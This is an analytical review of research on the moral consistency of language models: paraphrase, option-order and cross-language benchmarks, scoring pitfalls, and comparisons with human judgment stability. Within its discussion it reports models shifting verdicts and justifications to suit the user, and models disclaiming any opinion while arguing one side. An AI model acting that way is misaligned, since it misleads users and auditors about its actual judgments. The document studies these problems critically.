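- *Multilingual* consistency compares answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

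For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read off the probability that the model gives each option. They find the distribution closest to all the model's answers and average the distances from it. The score is 0 if every answer is the same and at most about 0.46 if there are two options. (That maximum fits the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, although the printed formula has no root.)

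On related questions about US topics, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while 84 human participants averaged 0.29. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as people, and that base models, which have had no training as assistants, are mostly more consistent than chat models.

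Both comparisons favor answers that express only a weak preference. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another has reversed its most likely answer, but by my calculation it scores 0.07. A model that gives yes 0.6 under all five wordings scores 0. People had to pick an answer, so a participant with the same 60 percent leaning might say yes three times and no twice, which scores about 0.45. Base models may look consistent partly because they rarely give either answer a high probability.

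The models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Part of this difference could come from a tendency to answer yes. In the English questions about uncontroversial US topics, yes means support for the topic 94 percent of the time, so a model that always answered yes would look almost perfectly consistent. On controversial topics the figure is 65 percent, so the same model would seem to contradict itself. This tendency can't explain the whole difference, because paraphrase consistency was also higher on uncontroversial topics.

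*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) covers far more languages with much narrower questions. Its benchmark, MultiTP, uses the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine, which vary the species, number, gender, age, fitness and social status of those at risk. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the options in both orders, which produced 98,440 prompts. They tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

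The main score measures agreement with people, not consistency. For each of the six contrasts, such as young versus old, Jin and colleagues compare how often the model saves one side with how often people in the matching countries do. They combine the six gaps into a distance between 0 and 2.45. Only three Llama models scored below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it tended to choose the same side every time, such as always saving humans over pets.

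The score can penalize a model for being consistent. Suppose 70 percent of people choose the same side on each contrast. A model that always sides with this majority gets a distance of 0.73, while one that chooses at random gets 0.49, and a lower distance counts as better. This weakens the finding that models align about as well in small languages as in large ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in English, but a model that guesses in a language it barely understands could also score well.

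The consistency test was a smaller addition that used two Llama 3 models, 14 languages and five paraphrases of the prompt. It did not cover the other 17 models or the other 93 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent for coin tosses. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56. The paper adds that agreement is higher when only three answers have to match, but with two possible answers, at least three of the five always match.

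### Swapping the answer options

*Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) kept the wording fixed and rearranged the options. The questions come from MoralChoice, an earlier dataset with 687 easy scenarios and 680 hard ones. For example, an easy scenario has a teacher who catches a student cheating and can follow the school's procedure or assault the student, while a hard one has a dying mother who asks for help to end her life.

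Twelve models chose between A and B, then answered again after one of three swaps. The table shows how often they chose the same action on the hard scenarios. I calculated the averages from the listed scores.

| | Texts swapped, letters stay | Letters swapped, texts stay | Whole lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 51.6% | 58.3% | 75.4% |

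Whether a model looks consistent can depend on how the test rearranges the answer options. Llama-2-13b mostly answered B, so it looks consistent when each letter moves with its text, because B still labels the same answer. Gemma-2b seems to have preferred a position, so it looks consistent when only the letters move, because the text in that position stays the same. Either model could look inconsistent under the other rearrangement.

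Zhou and colleagues try to correct for both biases. They estimate position bias from the gap between the letter-swap score and the other two, and letter bias from the gap between the whole-line score and the other two. The corrected score is

$$C=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\tau_s\,(1-0.1\,D_s)$$

where τ is the consistency under swap *s*, and D combines the two bias estimates with signs that depend on the swap.

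The correction ignores the direction of the gaps, so Llama-2-13b gets a high position bias because its letter-swap score is far below its whole-line score, even though position bias would have pushed the letter-swap score above it. The paper notes that this model shows both biases strongly and leaves the cause open, but the formula alone would produce that result. The correction's signs also seem to be reversed. For whole-line swaps, D is position bias minus letter bias, so when letter bias is strong and has already inflated the score, the correction raises it further.

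The correction lowers the average of the three swaps only slightly, from 61.7 to 60.7 percent on hard scenarios and from 85.2 to 84.8 percent on easy ones. The text swap is a safer guide because both biases can only lower it. Its average on hard scenarios is 51.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random answers, although individual models ranged from 18.7 to 87.6 percent.

Removing the letters also made GPT-3.5-turbo more consistent on hard scenarios. Its consistency averaged 53.9 percent when the options were labeled A and B, and rose to 71.6 percent when it had to repeat its preferred option in full.

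### Comparing principles instead of verdicts

Models can give the same verdict for different reasons, so *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) compared the principles behind the answers. The study used Vicuna-13b, a small open model, to write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. Of the eleven models tested, nine answered all the paraphrases, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered only a tenth of them. Vicuna then summarized each question and its answer as a "rule of thumb", a short general principle about right and wrong.

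A further program turns the five rules for a question into embeddings and measures how similar each pair is. Each rule gets a weight *p*, which is its share of the total similarity, and the score builds on the entropy of these weights:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. Five identical rules each get a weight of one fifth, and so do five rules that are all equally unlike one another. Entropy is at its maximum in both cases, so a second factor, the average similarity, has to distinguish agreement from disagreement. The formula as printed would give five identical rules a score of 2.25 on a scale that should end at 1. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the software presumably uses a different formula.

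GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score, 0.681, when Bonagiri and colleagues compared the answers directly. When they compared the rules of thumb instead, it scored 0.478, behind Llama-2-13b at 0.575. Scores based on the rules correlated slightly better with human judgments of whether answers matched (0.59, against 0.56 for scores based on the answers). A low score does not necessarily mean that the answers contradict each other, because two answers can support the same action while emphasizing different principles.

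The study did include a repeat test on 500 questions. As the temperature rose, answers to the same question became less consistent, while consistency across paraphrases barely changed. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is built into the models. But the gap between the two measures shrinks at higher temperatures, so more of the inconsistency across paraphrases is ordinary noise.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looked for contradictions within a single ethical theory. The researchers wrote four scenarios and attached arguments in the style of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (by outcomes) or virtue ethics (by character), without naming the theory. They wrote three arguments per theory for each scenario, which made 36 prompts for each of three small open models. Gemini and human annotators translated the replies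 into formal logic, and the researchers then checked each pair of replies for conflicts.

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. That figure represents seven of the nine pairs that used arguments about duty in one scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across the whole study, the listed rates amount to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18 percent.

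Some of those conflicts are doubtful. In the dementia scenario, one prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule before her welfare. Both end by asking whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" means lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. Llama replies to the first that the answer depends on motives and consequences, and to the second that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions are not equivalent, but most readers would see two similar, noncommittal answers.

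Other conflicts look more real. In a scenario about library funding, Llama treated equal distribution as an obligation in one reply but allowed in another that favoring busy branches might be justified. Even there, the prompts supplied different facts. In one, rural branches served people with no alternative, and in the other, equal funding would overwhelm the busy branches.

### How the scoring rule can change the ranking

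An invented example shows how much a comparison between models depends on the consistency score used. Two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in five wordings. Model Y nearly always says yes. It does so in all five wordings on 60 questions and in four of the five on the other 40. Model D's answers vary with the question. It gives the same answer in all five wordings on 72 questions, half of them yes and half no, and splits three to two on the other 28, with yes the majority answer in half of those.

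| Score | Model Y | Model D | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five answers agree | 100% | 72% | Y |
| Average agreement between two wordings | 84.0% | 83.2% | Y, barely |
| All five answers agree | 60% | 72% | D |
| One minus average entropy | 0.71 | 0.73 | D, barely |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.09 | 0.66 | D |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Y |

Entropy here measures how evenly the answers to each question split between yes and no. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split 0.97 bits. A three-to-two split therefore counts as only about 1.35 times as bad as a four-to-one split under entropy, compared with 1.5 times under average agreement, and this small difference is enough to reverse the ranking.

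Kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Model Y answers yes 92 percent of the time, so two independent answers from it would match with probability 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853. Its actual agreement of 0.84 is slightly lower. Model D answers yes half the time, so its answers would match by chance with probability only 0.5.

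Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Two doctors can agree on nearly every patient and still get a low kappa if the disease is rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the paradox tends to appear once one answer makes up more than 60 percent of the total, and suggests AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the last two rows of the table should be read separately.

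Kappa gives Model Y a low score, which is useful in an audit of values because answers that hardly vary reveal little about what the model would object to. But kappa would give a similarly low score to a model with firm views if nearly every question called for a yes. The best remedy is to choose questions so that yes and no are both common answers, or to ask each question in reverse as well. Reporting the share of yes answers next to any of these scores would also show immediately that Model Y's answers hardly vary.

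### Weaknesses the benchmarks share

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 28 (41 percent) measured consistency. That count covers consistency across repeated questions and across similar scenarios, so fewer papers can have measured the two separately. Three quarters of the reviewed papers compared models with a reference answer, even though reasonable people disagree about many moral questions.

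Most of the benchmarks above don't properly measure a noise floor, meaning how much a model's replies vary when the same prompt is repeated. Jin and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which is no substitute for repeating the prompts. Nokhiz and colleagues compared one reply per prompt, so some of their conflicts could be the kind of noise that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured. ValueConsistency mostly avoids sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities directly, but many commercial services no longer provide them.

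Models also wrote much of the test material and graded some of the results. Vicuna wrote both the paraphrases and the rules of thumb for SaGE, so an odd summary could be mistaken for an inconsistency in the model under test. For ValueConsistency's open-ended questions, Llama 3 judged the stance of every reply, including its own, though it agreed fairly well with two other models (median kappa of 0.7). ValueConsistency's paraphrases were mostly sound. Moore and colleagues read all the English ones and removed only three of the 657 on controversial topics, each of which subtly changed the meaning.

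Translations got less attention. GPT-4 translated ValueConsistency, and bilingual annotators checked that the paraphrases in each language matched one another. This check would miss an error that all the paraphrases shared. For MultiTP, the researchers read samples in several major languages and had crowd workers rate translations in 44 of the 107 languages. The other 63 have no ratings, and they include some where Google Translate is probably weakest.

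In addition to their translated benchmarks, Farid and colleagues tested models on UniMoral, which contains scenarios and human judgments collected separately in each language. The models still performed differently across languages, so translation errors probably don't explain the whole difference. But because the scenarios also differ between languages, the comparison can't show how a model would judge the same case in two languages.

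Forced choices are another problem. To prevent refusals, MultiTP starts the model's answer with words to the effect that the car "should save" and has the model complete the sentence. Newer models in the study refused more often, especially on questions about gender. A forced answer may therefore reflect the word the model is most likely to write next more than a stable preference. A benchmark could preserve information about when models refuse or hedge by recording refusals and "it depends" as verdicts.

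The dilemmas in these benchmarks come from a narrow range of sources. Snoswell and colleagues found that 54 percent of the papers they reviewed used artificial dilemmas, only 20 percent used cases from real life, and almost all the theoretical frameworks were Western. MultiTP compares models with people from 130 countries, but its questions are all trolley problems. ValueConsistency includes topics for China, Germany and Japan, but these were chosen using an American company's model, and the human participants answered only questions about US topics.

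Published questions can also end up in training data. The review found that 96 percent of the papers used fixed sets of questions. Jin and colleagues argue that models could not have seen their newly generated dilemmas. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but the dataset has been public since then. Leakage could lower consistency if a model has memorized the original question and answers only that wording differently. It could raise consistency if the model has seen all the paraphrases together and answers them all alike.

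### Tests on newer models

The models tested in a benchmark become outdated even faster than its questions. Nokhiz and colleagues published in August 2026, but two of their three models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were small and already old. Other work from 2026 covers stronger models but tests consistency less thoroughly.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched on and off (or, for Gemini, set low). Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of a paraphrased scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, since their scores differ by at most one pair. Madur also asked each question three times, and the verdicts varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full set, so a single inconsistent pair could easily be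 noise. Switching on reasoning changed between 1 and 9 percent of the verdicts.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger paraphrase check, with 262 pairs of prompts and four runs of each paraphrase. In one prompt, rain is falling on an unframed watercolor and on a dog in a waterproof coat, and the model must choose which to move first. Across four models, paraphrasing did not reliably change how often they put the living subject first on average. This average does not show how often individual answers flipped.

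*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses MoralChoice as one of three tests of whether further training improves a model's moral judgment. The test reverses the order of the options and checks whether the verdict stays the same. The paper treats this as a measure of consistency, separate from tests of whether the model simply sides with the person telling the story.

### What a round-trip benchmark would need

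None of the five main benchmarks translates a question away and back and then asks it again.

| Benchmark | What changes | Part of a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| ValueConsistency | Wording, related question, format, language | Outward half for wording; an answer round trip for languages, because each option has a counterpart |
| MultiTP | Language, wording | Outward half; compares languages only through average choices |
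| SaGE | Wording | Outward half |
| Symmetric moral consistency | Letters and order of the options | Answer round trip with an exact return |
| *Incoherent by Design?* | The argument attached to a scenario | Outward half, with a change of meaning |

Translation researchers have already built the missing round-trip procedure. In M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues have the model translate each sentence back in a separate request with no context, so it can't copy the original. Skorobogat and colleagues also translate text out and back. But both benchmarks score the returned text without asking a model for an ethical judgment on it.

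As of early December 2026, no benchmark seems to run the full round trip on ethical questions. The closest is still the Political Compass experiment by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. In their survey, Novikova and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare languages and combine automatic scores with human evaluation, because most research on consistency uses only English and many studies rely on automatic scores alone.

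A first version of the benchmark would not cost much. ValueConsistency contains 1,048 English wordings of questions on US topics, and its authors have already read these wordings. Asking each original and each returned version twice would take 4,192 calls per model for the first pivot language and 2,096 for each additional one, plus the translations. Having people check for changes of meaning would be harder, and the benchmark would also need the other control arms described earlier.

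A round-trip benchmark should publish every answer, not only a score, so that other researchers can calculate kappa, entropy or excess disagreement. To limit leakage, the organizers could keep part of the question set private and replace it regularly. They would also need questions first written in languages other than English, with English as the pivot, because otherwise the benchmark would show only how well English questions keep their meaning in round-trip translation.

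## What stable answers show about a model's values

An auditor who finds that a model keeps 90 percent of its verdicts still has to work out what this shows about the model's values. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes how stable judgments relate to values in people. If someone condemns a lie because she values honesty, she should also condemn lies about other subjects and to other listeners. At the very least, she should give the same judgment when she meets the same case again. Repeating a question is therefore a minimal test of whether the answer reflects a value. Failing the test counts against such a value, but passing it shows little about how she would judge a different case.

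Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to language models, and they disagree most about what a failure means.

### Three explanations of an unstable answer

One explanation is that the model has no settled view. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two now-outdated models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the 62 Political Compass statements with ten different wordings of the opening question. One wording asked for the model's "view", for example, and another for its "thoughts". Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral with 14. Changing the wording could move either model further across the Compass than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions.

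Röttger and colleagues conclude that on some statements a model resembles a person with a stable opinion, while on others its answers vary as if they came from different characters. They advise researchers to make claims only about the setting they tested.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also asked the models to write opinion pieces and similar texts about the statements. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Random draws would have produced shifts in both directions, so one of the formats probably pushed the answers in one direction.

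In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found similar instability in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how a question is asked.

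Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who ran the Political Compass round trip through German, treat a model's score as a joint property of the model, the language, the wording and the questionnaire. This doesn't require the model to have political preferences, or to lack them. Their five models stayed in the left-libertarian region on average in all three languages, even though their order changed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. An auditor could therefore defend the claim that a model scores left of center, but would need much more support to claim that it scores half a unit to the left of a competitor.

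Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models do have coherent preferences, which a single badly designed question can hide. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They put each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and then looked for one set of numbers that would explain all the choices:

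$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y depends on each outcome's average utility μ and variance σ². Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the scaled difference between the averages into that probability. If the fitted utilities match the model's choices well, the choices reflect a consistent ranking. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples.

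When they had little preference between two outcomes, some models always picked A or always picked B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the format has no "neither" option. As evidence, they report that the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better after averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into 50–50 preferences. But an ordinary bias towards one letter, just strong enough to decide close cases, would produce the same improvement. In either case, a choice that changes with the order indicates a weak preference on that pair and is little evidence about the rest of the ranking.

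### What evidence would separate them

An auditor can distinguish between the explanations by trying to predict the model's answers in a format not used in the original measurement. If the model has a coherent ranking, its average answer over many wordings should predict its choices in new wordings and in free text, and most flips should occur between options it ranks close together. If it has no settled view, the average should predict very little. If the procedure is responsible for the answers, they should shift in a regular way whenever the auditor changes it, as they did when the models Röttger tested stopped choosing from a list.

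Mazeika and colleagues have some of the evidence their explanation needs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, across different option labels, and with and without long software logs before the question. However, the outcomes included both saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving a parrot. Rankings over such a wide range can correlate strongly even if many close comparisons flip.

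Studies disagree most sharply about how models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" in every comparison.

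Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced choice produced the apparent bias. That is plausible, but a model that had learned to say that all lives count equally would also choose the midpoint, even if a bias affected its other decisions. A better test could avoid asking about the value of lives and instead have the model divide a relief budget among regions with identical needs, changing only the country names. If the allocations followed the four-point ranking, that would suggest the bias affects decisions outside the questionnaire.

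Different explanations can also apply to different questions put to the same model. The Llama model in the self-driving-car dilemmas had a fairly steady preference for people over pets but almost no preference between men and women.

### Why a stable answer is weak evidence

The simplest problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives every user, in every language, the answer that hiding income from the tax office harms nobody, it will pass every round-trip check on that question.

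A stable answer may also be a stock phrase from training. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass options without requiring them to choose one, four never gave a valid answer. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies from across the ten models. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Yet 22 of the replies went on to argue for one side only. An audit that recorded the disclaimer as the model's answer would find almost perfect stability and miss the one-sided arguments.

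Developers can also train a model on the very answers that an audit will score. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained models to match their answers across languages. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. For each question *q* with options *o*₁ and *o*₂, the main part of the training objective was

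$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log P(o_1\mid q)-(1-p)\log P(o_2\mid q)$$

where *p* is the share of the assembly that voted for *o*₁. This loss is lowest when the model chooses *o*₁ with probability *p*. It rewards the right letter and takes no account of the model's reasons or of what it does elsewhere.

The paper reports that this training reduced political bias and that the effect generalized to new scenarios. The main test is less demanding than "new scenarios" suggests. It used 2,550 held-out questions, but the full set contained only 373 outcomes, each appearing in about 68 questions on average. If the split was random, the model had already seen nearly every test outcome during training, in other pairings.

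Finally, a model's behavior can differ from its answers. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six models rate 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing five times each. The reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean the descriptions kept the same relative ratings every time. The instructions called for answers that reflected consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have raised these figures.

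Oliver and colleagues also cite two earlier findings that limit what such reliability can show. Models' scores on a questionnaire about abstract moral principles did not correlate with their ratings of concrete cases, and neither measure predicted how the models chose between competing moral statements. All three measures rely on answers to questions, and a model's actions could differ further. A model that always advises the user not to report his friend's hidden income might flag that income without being asked if she used it for her bookkeeping.

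### When a verdict should change

A test that rewarded unchanged verdicts would penalize some correct changes, because moral reasoning is *defeasible*. A new fact can overturn a moral conclusion that was reasonable before, whereas a valid mathematical proof stays valid whatever else one learns. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which one should normally keep, but not after learning on the way that one's child has had a medical emergency.

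They argue that a verdict should respond to facts like the emergency and ignore the order of the arguments, small talk and the answer the user hopes for. When a verdict changes, the model's explanation may not reveal which of these caused it. In their simulated conversations, models adjusted both their verdicts and their justifications to suit the user. Many dilemmas also have more than one defensible answer, so a model can argue persuasively for either side. To test a suspected cause, the auditor has to rerun the conversation without it and see whether the verdict changes.

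Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer measured how much morally relevant details matter in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, from March 2026. They started with 302 difficult scenarios in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then made up to three small changes to each scenario:

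- A *consequentialist* version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance "to prevent greater loss of life".
- An *emotional* version describes the suffering vividly, for instance with "terrified screams".
- A *relational* version replaces strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as "your family".

Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, across three question formats, both orders of the actions and ten repetitions. This averages out most of the noise and option bias that affected earlier studies. In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The added details made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. The models that had kept to the rule most strictly shifted about as much as the others, so stable answers to the original scenarios did not predict stable answers once the details changed.

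Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on which detail was added. Replacing the hostages with one's family changes the facts, and many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, though a strict impartialist would disagree. The other two versions add much less. A reader who knows the hostages will otherwise die can already infer that killing the leader saves lives and that the hostages are frightened. That reader would have little reason to change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the shift could come from adding text of any kind.

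The researchers compared the models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People shifted by 12.2 points for the relational version, 10.5 for the emotional one and 8.3 for the consequentialist one, whereas most models responded most to the consequentialist version. A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios also poorly predicted whether it shifted on the same scenarios as they did. The rankings of individual models are uncertain, though, because with 20 scenarios a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance.

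A developer can turn this sensitivity up or down without retraining the model. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed each original scenario and its altered version. The weighted average of the differences gave them a direction *s*, which they added to the model's activations *h* while it was answering:

$$\hat h = h+\alpha s$$

The researchers then rescaled the result to its original length. Negative values of α reduced the effect of the added details and eventually reversed it, while positive values increased it. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity and a personal assistant might need more. An auditor could not tell from the verdicts alone whether a model had treated the family tie as irrelevant or a developer had subtracted its influence.

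### Should the verdict depend on the user's language?

The best reason to allow such variation is that a user's language is evidence about their situation. Someone who asks in German about a friend's hidden income probably lives under German tax law, and may live among people who see reporting a friend differently than Americans do. An adviser who gave everyone the American answer in translation would be consistent but not very helpful. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) offers modest support, finding that models usually, though not always, came closer to a country's surveyed values when questioned in that country's language.

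The same study found that the models' answers for all the countries were very close together, near the middle of most scales, and markedly different from the survey results. Khan and colleagues also found a mismatch when they explicitly asked models to answer as people from particular countries would. The distance between the models' answers and real ones was 6.14 times the average distance between countries with one prompt, and still 1.94 times with an automatically optimized prompt. On average, then, a country's real answers were closer to another country's than to a model's imitation of them. A difference between a model's German and English verdicts may therefore have little to do with what Germans and Americans think.

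Language is also a crude guide to where someone lives. A Spanish speaker may be in Madrid, Lima or Houston, and many people ask in whichever language they type fastest. If the user's circumstances justify a difference between the verdicts in two languages, that difference should largely disappear once the user states them. A Spanish speaker who says she lives in Houston should get the same advice about Texas law as her English-speaking neighbor. If the verdicts still differ, defending the difference requires another reason, such as that the two languages divide up concepts like guilt and fault differently.

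Levy Yeyati and colleagues raise a political objection to answers that differ between languages. People who use a model in Spanish normally don't see what it tells people in English, so they cannot protest a difference or switch products because of it. Audits and public scrutiny focus on English, which gives companies more reason to correct the English answers. The researchers did not observe how companies divide this work, and they note that differences in training data or in users could also explain the gaps they found. Their objection would apply even to a well-intentioned policy of adapting to local values, unless the company published what it varied.

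### How stable are people's moral judgments?

Holding models to a standard of stability that people do not meet would be unfair. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated the same actions again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize.

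The ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.66. On average, 49 percent of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. About 11 percent more moved onto or off the midpoint, so the flip rate is roughly 25 percent if "neither" counts as a verdict. The share who crossed the midpoint ranged from 8 percent on a dilemma about organ transplants to 20 percent on one about gas, and 54 percent of participants crossed it at least once.

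Most of these changes do not seem to have come from further thought. Participants who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. In a third session, the people who had already reversed a judgment were more likely to do so again, which we would not expect if they had found a good reason and settled on a new view. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgments about dilemmas.

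These numbers can't be compared directly with the models'. The 4 to 13 percent noise floor on Reddit stories comes from a mix of easier and harder cases, with no week of ordinary life between runs. The human correlation of 0.66 measures whether people kept their relative positions on each dilemma, while Oliver and colleagues' reliabilities measure whether 90 cases kept theirs. Röttger and colleagues write that models are clearly much less stable than people, but they didn't test people on their ten wordings, which allow many more chances for contradiction than two sessions do.

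An occasional reversal on a hard dilemma does not prove that a model has no values, because most of the human participants, who do have values, also reversed their answers occasionally.

People's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a heavy man off a bridge would stop a train from killing five other people. In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants chose to push him when reading in their native language and 33 percent when reading in a foreign one. In the second, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18 and 44 percent.

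The second experiment also tested two other explanations. Spanish speakers were more willing to push the man when using English, and English speakers when using Spanish, so the cause was not the culture that goes with either language. It is also unlikely that people struggled with the text and answered at random. In a milder version, where a switch diverts the train, 81 percent chose to sacrifice one person in their native language and 80 percent did so in the foreign one. Random answers would have pulled the second figure towards 50 percent.

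Later research mostly found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, compared with about 0.7 when the second experiment's percentages are converted by a standard method. The analysis found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was very small.

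The cause is also in dispute. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional response. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) replicated the footbridge result but found that weaker emotions did not explain it. It proposed instead that people have less access to moral norms in a foreign language. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect did not depend on proficiency, but *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency does matter for personal dilemmas. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

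The human effect is at best a partial excuse for a model whose verdicts change with the language. The closest human parallel is a person using a language they know less well, so the comparison fits a small model answering in Urdu better than a large one answering in Chinese. The human effect is also most reliable in dilemmas about personally killing someone, while Li and colleagues found the models' shifts in everyday conflicts from Reddit. Costa and colleagues themselves say that a person's answer should not depend on the language as long as the person understands the problem.

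Inconsistency can also affect far more people when it comes from a widely used model than from a person. A person who wavers usually affects a few people, and one friend's wavering may offset another's. If a model is more lenient in Chinese, the same bias can reach millions of people who ask it for advice in that language.
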